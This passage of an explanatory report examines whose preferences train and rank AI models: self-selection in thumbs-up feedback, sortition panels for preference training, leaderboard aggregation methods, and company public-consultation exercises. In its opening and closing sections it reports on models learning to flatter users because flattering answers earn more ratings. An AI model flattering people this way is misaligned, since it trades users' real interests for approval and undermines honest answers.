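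OpenAI could test for self-selection by asking a random sample of users to rate the same kinds of answers that volunteers rated. Suppose flattering and plain answers each satisfied 70% of the random sample, but volunteers gave thumbs-up to 85% of the flattering answers and 70% of the plain ones. Satisfied users would then be about 2.4 times as likely as dissatisfied users to rate a flattering answer, but equally likely to rate a plain one, so self-selection would explain the whole difference. If the random sample's figures matched the volunteers', self-selection would explain none of it. Neither of OpenAI's accounts includes such a comparison.

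If the clicks came from unusual users, a more representative sample would help. If most users enjoy flattery, training on a perfectly representative sample would reward it just as strongly, and the developer would need other evidence that flattery is bad for users. OpenAI's plans mostly address this second problem. The company said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction, test for flattery and let concerns about a model's behavior block a release even when user tests look good. It also planned to let interested users try some models early, which could reveal flattery even though those users would again be volunteers.

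### Why developers use this feedback anyway

Paid raters usually follow a developer's guidelines, and Han and colleagues argue that the raters' judgments may not reflect what everyday users want. Users' reactions also cost little to collect and come from real conversations. Across ten versions of Meta's chatbot, the reward model's average score on 10,000 fixed prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in heart reactions when each version went live. The score is useful for predicting reactions, but the correlation doesn't show that those reactions reflect the views of users who never react.

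Better evidence comes from outcomes that users don't have to report. New Meta AI users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active the following week, and those who gave more thumbs-down were less likely. This is only a correlation, and people who like chatbots may be more likely both to give hearts and to return. In a live comparison at Cursor, training on users' responses increased the share of Composer's edits that stayed in users' code by 2.3% and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.1%. These gains are small, but keeping an edit reflects what a programmer wants from the tool more closely than clicking a button does.

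Feedback can also tell a model about a specific mistake. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, planted errors in good answers to 500 difficult questions, mostly about programming and mathematics. For example, they removed the condition from a command to delete inactive accounts, so that it would delete every account. Gemini 3 Flash wrote simulated user feedback about each error. It and a smaller model, Qwen3 8B, then tried to improve the answers, with and without that feedback. A judge model checked whether they had fixed the error:

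| Feedback | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 49% |
| Says only that something is wrong | 90% | 60% |
| Says what is wrong | 93% | 66% |
| Says how to fix it | 96% | 81% |

The most detailed feedback raised the share of errors the models fixed by 9 to 32 percentage points. Feedback indicating only that something was wrong, the type closest to a thumbs-down, raised it by 3 to 10 points.

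The researchers also tried comments from 1,000 real conversations. The share of problems resolved rose from 70% to 89% for the larger model and from 26% to 53% for the smaller one. These figures are less reliable because the judge model agreed with human reviewers much less about real conversations than about planted errors. The researchers had also kept only negative comments that would apply to anyone asking the same question. This excluded about half of all the comments, such as a request for a vegan version of a recipe.

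Developers who rely on AI judges may underestimate the value of user feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues selected the real conversations in which feedback had led to a fix and the model had failed without it. A strong judge model preferred the corrected answer in only 34% of these cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. Judges seemed to favor changes in style over corrections of substance. The researchers conclude that feedback can contain information that language models lack, which more training on AI-generated judgments might not provide.

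Self-selection does little harm to this use of feedback, because developers can check a reported error, just as planners can check a reported hazard. But a reward model trained on the share of thumbs-up ratings depends on who chose to rate. The study tested only whether feedback helps models revise answers, though the researchers expect it to help in training too.

Planting the errors also makes the feedback more complete than it would be in practice. The same model planted each error and wrote the feedback about it, so every error got an accurate complaint. A real user who doesn't notice the missing condition won't complain about it, and may even click thumbs-up.

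## Choosing whose preferences train and rank AI models

A developer can choose its raters instead of training on the opinions of whoever happens to give feedback. It then has to decide whom the raters should represent and how to combine their judgments when they disagree. Public rankings of AI models, which often depend on volunteers, raise the same questions.

### Who the raters have been

In the best-known early case, OpenAI relied on about 40 contractors, most of them English speakers, to train InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT (Türkoğlu, 2026, *Large Language Models*). Labelers preferred the resulting model to a version of GPT-3 more than 100 times its size, so a few dozen people can greatly change a model's behavior. OpenAI's researchers acknowledged that the group didn't represent everyone who would use the model or be affected by it.

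PRISM, a public dataset from 2024, covers far more people. Participants from several countries talked with chatbots and scored competing answers, and 1,394 of them left usable preferences. PRISM also records traits such as age, education and religion, which public preference data rarely includes, according to Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*. Researchers can use these traits to weight PRISM's raters to match a population, but the traits don't show how people who join such a study differ from similar people who don't.

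Much less is known about the volunteers on Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. Anyone can enter a prompt there, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) wanted to compare groups of voters in Arena's public data, but the only identifier they had was the language of the prompt. They could not tell whether a vote came from a retired teacher or an AI engineer.

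The French government runs a similar site, compar:IA. It collected more than 250,000 votes between October 2024 and February 2026, and about 89% of its data is in French (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026, *compar:IA*). The site requires no account and doesn't ask for a user's age, profession or education. This protects privacy and makes it easier to take part, but nobody can weight the votes to match the French population. The team says its users tend to be people already interested in AI or digital tools. Users also know that the site may publish their prompts, so many avoid entering confidential work, and the ranking may be a poor guide to professional use.

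The mix of voters can change quickly. PIX, a French platform that teaches and certifies digital skills, has added compar:IA to its AI course, and the team expected more than 1.5 million students to use the site this way in 2026. The site had attracted just over 300,000 visitors by February. If one student in ten voted once, that would add 150,000 votes, and the ranking could shift even if no model or opinion had changed. Lessons bring in people who wouldn't have visited the site on their own, but mostly students.

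### Selecting a panel by lottery

Citizens' assemblies, in which members of the public discuss a political question, also depend on people who agree to take part. Their organizers often use sortition, or selection by lottery:

1. They collect a pool of volunteers and record traits such as age, gender and education.
2. They set quotas, which are minimum and maximum numbers of panel members with each trait, using population statistics.
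3. Software works out a lottery over panels that meet every quota.
4. They draw one panel.

Many lotteries can satisfy the same quotas. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) introduces the LEXIMIN rule for choosing among them. The rule makes the lowest of the volunteers' chances of selection as high as possible, then the second-lowest, and so on.

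Suppose a panel of two needs one man and one woman, and one person under 40 and one over 40. Ten people volunteer: four younger men, four older women, one older man and one younger woman. A valid panel has either a younger man and an older woman, which gives 16 possible pairs, or the older man and the younger woman. If the organizer picked one of these 17 pairs at random, the older man and the younger woman would each have a 6% chance of selection, and everyone else would have a 24% chance. LEXIMIN instead picks the older man and the younger woman 20% of the time, which gives all ten volunteers a 20% chance.

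Quotas usually make it impossible to give every volunteer the same chance of selection. Suppose 700 of 1,000 volunteers have a degree, compared with 35% of the population. To match the population, a panel of 100 needs 35 graduates and 65 others, so each graduate has a 5% chance of selection and each of the others has about a 22% chance.

This corrects the panel's mix of education levels, but like weighting, it can't correct for differences between volunteers and non-volunteers within the same group. Assembly organizers often reduce this problem by sending the first invitations to randomly chosen households. A lottery among people who found a website on their own lacks that protection.

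### Training a model on a panel's preferences

Sana and colleagues used sortition to choose whose preferences would train a language model. They treated PRISM's 1,394 raters as the pool of volunteers and set quotas to match US adults on seven traits: ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. The largest panel that could meet the quotas had 145 members.

They trained models with direct preference optimization, which adjusts a language model to favor the answers that raters preferred, without a separate reward model. Let L_i be the average training error on rater i's comparisons. The "hard panel" version uses only the k people drawn in the lottery and minimizes

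(1/k) × Σ L_i, summed over the panel

The "soft panel" version uses everyone and weights each rater by π_i, their chance of selection:

(1/k) × Σ π_i × L_i, summed over all raters

Because π_i is the share of draws in which rater i would serve, the second formula is the average of the first over all the panels the lottery could draw. With a single trait, soft weighting amounts to post-stratification, so in the example with graduates it gives each non-graduate 4.3 times the weight of a graduate.

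The researchers compared these versions with a model trained on the full pool, a model trained on 230 US raters PRISM had marked as representative, and a model with no preference training. They repeated the comparison with Llama models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters.

To judge the results, they used 75 principles from Collective Constitutional AI, a 2023 project in which about 1,000 US adults proposed and voted on rules for an AI system. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle and ranked the five models' answers to every question. It did this five times, with the answers in random order, which produced 15,000 rankings. The last column shows how many of the other four models each 8-billion-parameter model beat on average:

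| Training data | Raters | Comparisons | Models beaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard panel | 145 | 5,737 | 2.46 |
| US-representative subset | 230 | 9,541 | 2.12 |
| Soft panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2.01 |
| Full pool | 1,394 | 57,750 | 1.93 |
| No preference training | – | – | 1.49 |

In direct comparisons, the hard panel's model beat the full pool's model 61.8% of the time and the US subset's model 57.6% of the time. The soft panel's model beat the full pool's model only 52.0% of the time. The order was the same at all three model sizes, and the panels' advantages grew with size.

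Sana and colleagues conclude that demographic representativeness makes models better reflect the public's values, but their own results give some reasons to doubt this. The soft version is meant to match the average of all possible hard panels, so if representativeness explained the hard panel's success, the soft version should have done nearly as well, but it did much worse. The researchers drew only one panel, which may have been a lucky draw, and their confidence intervals don't account for that possibility.

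How often each comparison was repeated in training could also matter. Every model received the same number of training steps, so the hard panel's comparisons came up about 20 times each and the full pool's only twice. The two models trained on small datasets beat the two trained on the large one at every size. When the researchers retrained the small-data models for fewer steps, the order stayed the same, but the panel's comparisons still came up more than 12 times each. A model trained on a panel of 145 raters picked at random, without quotas, would have helped separate these explanations, but the five models compared didn't include one.

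It is also unclear whose values the panel represented. The panel matched the US population on the seven traits, but only 56 of its 145 members were in the United States. Yet the model trained on the panel's preferences scored higher on principles written by Americans than the model trained on the US subset. GPT-5.2 may have given higher scores to answers that were better in general, especially since the starting models had no earlier training as chatbots and could be less fluent.

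The small advantage of soft weighting may not come entirely from demographics. The soft version gave each rater equal influence before applying the weights, while the full-pool baseline apparently counted every comparison equally, which gave more influence to people who rated more answers. The study shows that training on a sortition panel is practical, but showing that it makes a model more representative would require human judges and several independent panels.

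### What a leaderboard score averages

Arena and compar:IA turn votes into rankings with the Bradley–Terry model, which reward models also normally use. Under this model, a chatbot's chance of winning a vote depends only on its score and its opponent's score, not on who is voting.

The scores average over votes, so a person who votes 100 times counts as much as 100 people who vote once. Suppose 80% of the votes on chatbots A and B come from programmers, who prefer A 70% of the time, and the rest come from other people, who prefer A 20% of the time. A wins 60% of the votes and ranks first. If programmers cast half of the votes, A would win 45% and B would rank first.

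Arena's method corrects for one kind of selection by using inverse-probability weighting to keep frequently matched models from having too much influence (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026, *Pluralistic Leaderboards*). Arena knows how likely each pairing was because its software picks the models, but it doesn't know how likely each person was to visit and vote.

When two models are nearly tied, a few votes can decide first place. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*, searched older Arena data for the most influential votes. Deleting two of 57,477 votes swapped the top two models, both versions of GPT-4. In those two votes, the second-placed model had lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Deleting 17 of 109,892 basketball games also changed the top team in a similar ranking of NBA teams, so this sensitivity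 isn't unique to chatbots. But if deleting two votes can change which model ranks first, a slight change in who votes could too.

The ranking was much more stable on MT-bench, which uses carefully written questions and expert raters. The researchers had to delete 92 of its 3,355 human votes to change the top model. However, the preferences of experts may differ from those of ordinary users.

### Making room for a large minority

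A single ranking can fail a large group even when its members vote. In an example from Haghtalab and colleagues, 60% of users rank six models a, b, c, d, e, f, and the other 40% rank them in the opposite order. The Bradley–Terry ranking matches the majority's, so someone in the minority who tries the top three models gets their three least favorite.

Nobody can detect this problem from separate, anonymous votes. The researchers describe another population that produces the same result for every pair of models, but everyone's favorite is a, b or c, so a top three of a, b and c would suit that population perfectly. To tell the two populations apart, a leaderboard has to link several votes by the same person.

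Haghtalab and colleagues propose a test called local stability. A list of k models passes unless more than 1/k of the users prefer the same outside model to every model on it. In the example, the list of a, b and c fails because 40% of users, more than one-third, prefer f to all three. Replacing c with f fixes this because everyone's favorite is then on the list. A pluralistic leaderboard is meant to pass this test for its top two, its top three and every longer list.

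The proposed method asks each user to compare several models and chooses later comparisons based on earlier answers. In simulations with users based on Arena data, it passed the test for every list length. The Bradley–Terry ranking failed for the top four and top five when users with similar interests mostly agreed, but passed when their preferences were more varied.

The mathematical guarantee is much weaker than these results. For a full ranking, the best version of the proof shows that at most about 64/k of users would prefer the same outside model to the whole list, where k is the number of models on the list. For a top ten, that bound is 640%, so the proof guarantees nothing until the list has more than 64 models. The method also needs more effort from each volunteer, which could make participation more selective, because a user who wants to try one model and leave may not complete a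 series of comparisons.

A maximal lottery gives each model a probability instead of a rank. The probabilities are set so that a model drawn from the lottery wins at least half the time, on average, against any fixed opponent. If one model beats every other, it gets a probability of 100%. If preferences go in a circle, the lottery spreads the probability among several models. Adding copies of a model can't manipulate the result, since the copies only divide the original's share.

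However, the lottery can depend heavily on the mix of voters. Khalaf and colleagues describe three models and two groups of users. English speakers prefer model 1 to models 2 and 3, and prefer model 2 to model 3. Spanish speakers prefer 1 to 2, 2 to 3, and 3 to 1. Every preference is by 80% to 20%. With these figures, the lotteries are:

| Share of votes from English speakers | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
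|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 48% | 5% | 48% |
| 55% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

A shift of 10 points in turnout takes model 3 from nearly half of the lottery to nothing.

Khalaf and colleagues therefore propose robust lotteries, which do as well as possible under the worst plausible mix of groups. If any mix is possible, the robust lottery in this example chooses model 1 two-thirds of the time, model 2 one-third of the time and never model 3. It wins at least 40% of the time in each group against any opponent, whereas always choosing model 1 wins only 20% of the time among Spanish speakers against model 3. As with bridging scores, this result doesn't depend on which group turns out in larger numbers.

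On Arena's data, grouped by prompt language, the ordinary lottery gave all the probability to Gemini 2.5 Pro. The robust lottery split it among four models, which served the least satisfied group better and the most satisfied groups modestly worse. A second test used HUMAINE, the census-weighted ranking, with voters grouped by ethnicity. The models in these tests are now outdated, but the larger problem is that the method, like FairPO's training of summarizers, protects only groups that someone has labeled.

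### A group that never votes

No rule for combining votes, including bridging scores, can reflect a side that doesn't vote. Suppose a chatbot service has 1,000 users, 200 of whom are blind and use screen readers that don't work on its voting page. Of the 800 who vote, half prefer model x to y, half prefer y to x, and all rank model z last.

In one version of the story, z is the only model whose answers work well with a screen reader, and all 200 absent users would choose it. In another, they would all choose x. The votes are identical in both cases, so any rule that relies on the votes alone must produce the same result:

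| Method | Result for model z |
|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | Last place |
| Local stability | No voter gives a reason to include it |
| Maximal or robust lottery | Probability of 0 |

This is reasonable if the absent users like x, but if they need z, it ignores a fifth of the users. A rule that protects the least satisfied group doesn't help, because it applies only to groups that have voted.

A quota for blind users would at least show that they were missing, because the organizer couldn't fill it. The service could then repair the page or invite some blind users directly. But the organizer has to think of the trait first, and none of the seven traits in Sana and colleagues' quotas would have revealed that blind users were missing.

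### Companies that have asked the public

AI companies have begun to consult people more directly about how models should behave. Participants in Collective Constitutional AI, which involved Anthropic, contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Anthropic used the resulting principles to train an experimental model. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that this model showed less social bias than one trained on the standard principles.

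OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a later exercise that tested the company's existing rules. OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably disagree, ranked four possible answers to each and explained the ranking. Participants had to be able to read English but could give their explanations in their own language.

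OpenAI then had a language model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, the company's public document on how its models should behave. Participants agreed with this ranking about 80% of the time. If that figure refers to pairs of answers, a random ranking would match participants 50% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience.

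The 80% doesn't mean that 80% of people approve of the Model Spec, because participants never read it and OpenAI chose the prompts. The model that applied the rules had also learned from earlier human preference data, which could have brought its rankings closer to people's even where the document is vague.

OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. A researcher read the responses and wrote proposals, and a language model proposed changes and tested whether they made the rankings agree more closely with the participants'. OpenAI's staff then reviewed the proposals and adopted some. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that the company updated its guidance on political content. OpenAI declined a proposal to allow political content tailored to particular audiences and deferred one to allow erotica for adults.

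The participants advised OpenAI but didn't make the decisions. They never saw the final proposals, so OpenAI can't be sure it interpreted their views correctly. The company acknowledges that requiring English introduced selection bias and that 1,000 people is a small sample of the world's population.

For the *CoVal* dataset, which OpenAI published in January 2026, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) asked people to explain what they valued in answers to contested prompts, and turned the explanations into written scoring criteria. Scores based on these criteria predicted rankings that hadn't been used to produce the criteria. A developer who reads them can notice, for example, that people favor an answer because it is warm and not because it is accurate, which a thumbs-up doesn't reveal.

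Anthropic has surveyed both its users and the wider public. For one project, it asked 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries what they wanted from AI, according to its *Public Benefit Report* (2026). Many wanted more time for life outside work. The project largely missed people who had never tried AI or had tried it and disliked it.

A later survey of 51,993 Americans included them and weighted the answers to match the census on age, sex, education and race, according to 新智元's *Anthropic 5.2万人调查大曝光！美国人对AI已达成共识* (2026), a Chinese news report. When respondents chose their top three hopes for AI from a list, 48% included curing diseases such as cancer and Alzheimer's. Only 15% trusted AI companies to regulate themselves. The two projects asked different questions of people in different countries, so the difference between their results doesn't measure how users differ from the public. But a company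 that surveys only its users could easily mistake their hopes for everyone's.

These exercises have had limited influence so far. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* concludes that AI companies have explored democratic methods but have not adopted them in a meaningful way. Its examples include OpenAI's grant program Democratic Inputs to AI, whose projects had trouble with shifting opinions, biased selection of participants and combining views on polarizing issues. OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is still investing in collective alignment. Company staff still make the most important choices by deciding what to ask, whom to recruit and which results to adopt.

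### Questions that an average shouldn't settle

Even a perfectly representative average would be the wrong way to decide some questions. A majority can be mistaken about whether a medicine is safe, and most users may enjoy flattery that is bad for them. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) raises a different objection to Collective Constitutional AI, which is that the principles most participants chose would govern the model for everyone, including users who disagreed.

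One reply is that people don't all need the same model. OpenAI already lets users adjust a chatbot's personality, and suggests that it could eventually offer several sets of defaults reflecting different values. This works well for tone and answer length, but less well when an answer affects other people. If a user wants help manipulating voters, for example, the user's choice of personality can't settle whether the model should help, because the voters have an interest in that too.

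OpenAI gave a similar reason for not adopting every preference in its survey. Participants judged one conversation at a time, so they had little reason to consider what would happen if millions of people received the same kind of answer. This is a fair objection to following the survey automatically, but it also lets the company reject any result it dislikes. Outsiders can therefore judge the decision only if OpenAI publishes both the preference and its reason for overriding it.

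Another reply is to ask people what a chatbot should consider when it responds, rather than which answer they prefer. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) asked 500 Americans this about divisive questions, such as a request for advice about abortion. Participants then judged which considerations were wiser in that situation. The researchers combined the judgments into a "moral graph", a map with links from one value to another that people considered wiser.

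Values from people with relevant experience often ranked at the top, although nobody had named experts in advance. A consideration that only a few people thought of could therefore rank high if others recognized its merit when they saw it. A simple count of first answers would have placed it near the bottom.

This still depends on who takes part. If nobody with the relevant experience joins, the ideas that come from that experience may never be suggested, and the other participants won't have a chance to recognize their merit. When a question mainly affects one group, a developer may do better to recruit from that group than from the whole population. A representative panel of 145 Americans would probably include only one or two wheelchair users, too few to learn what wheelchair users need from a chatbot that plans journeys.
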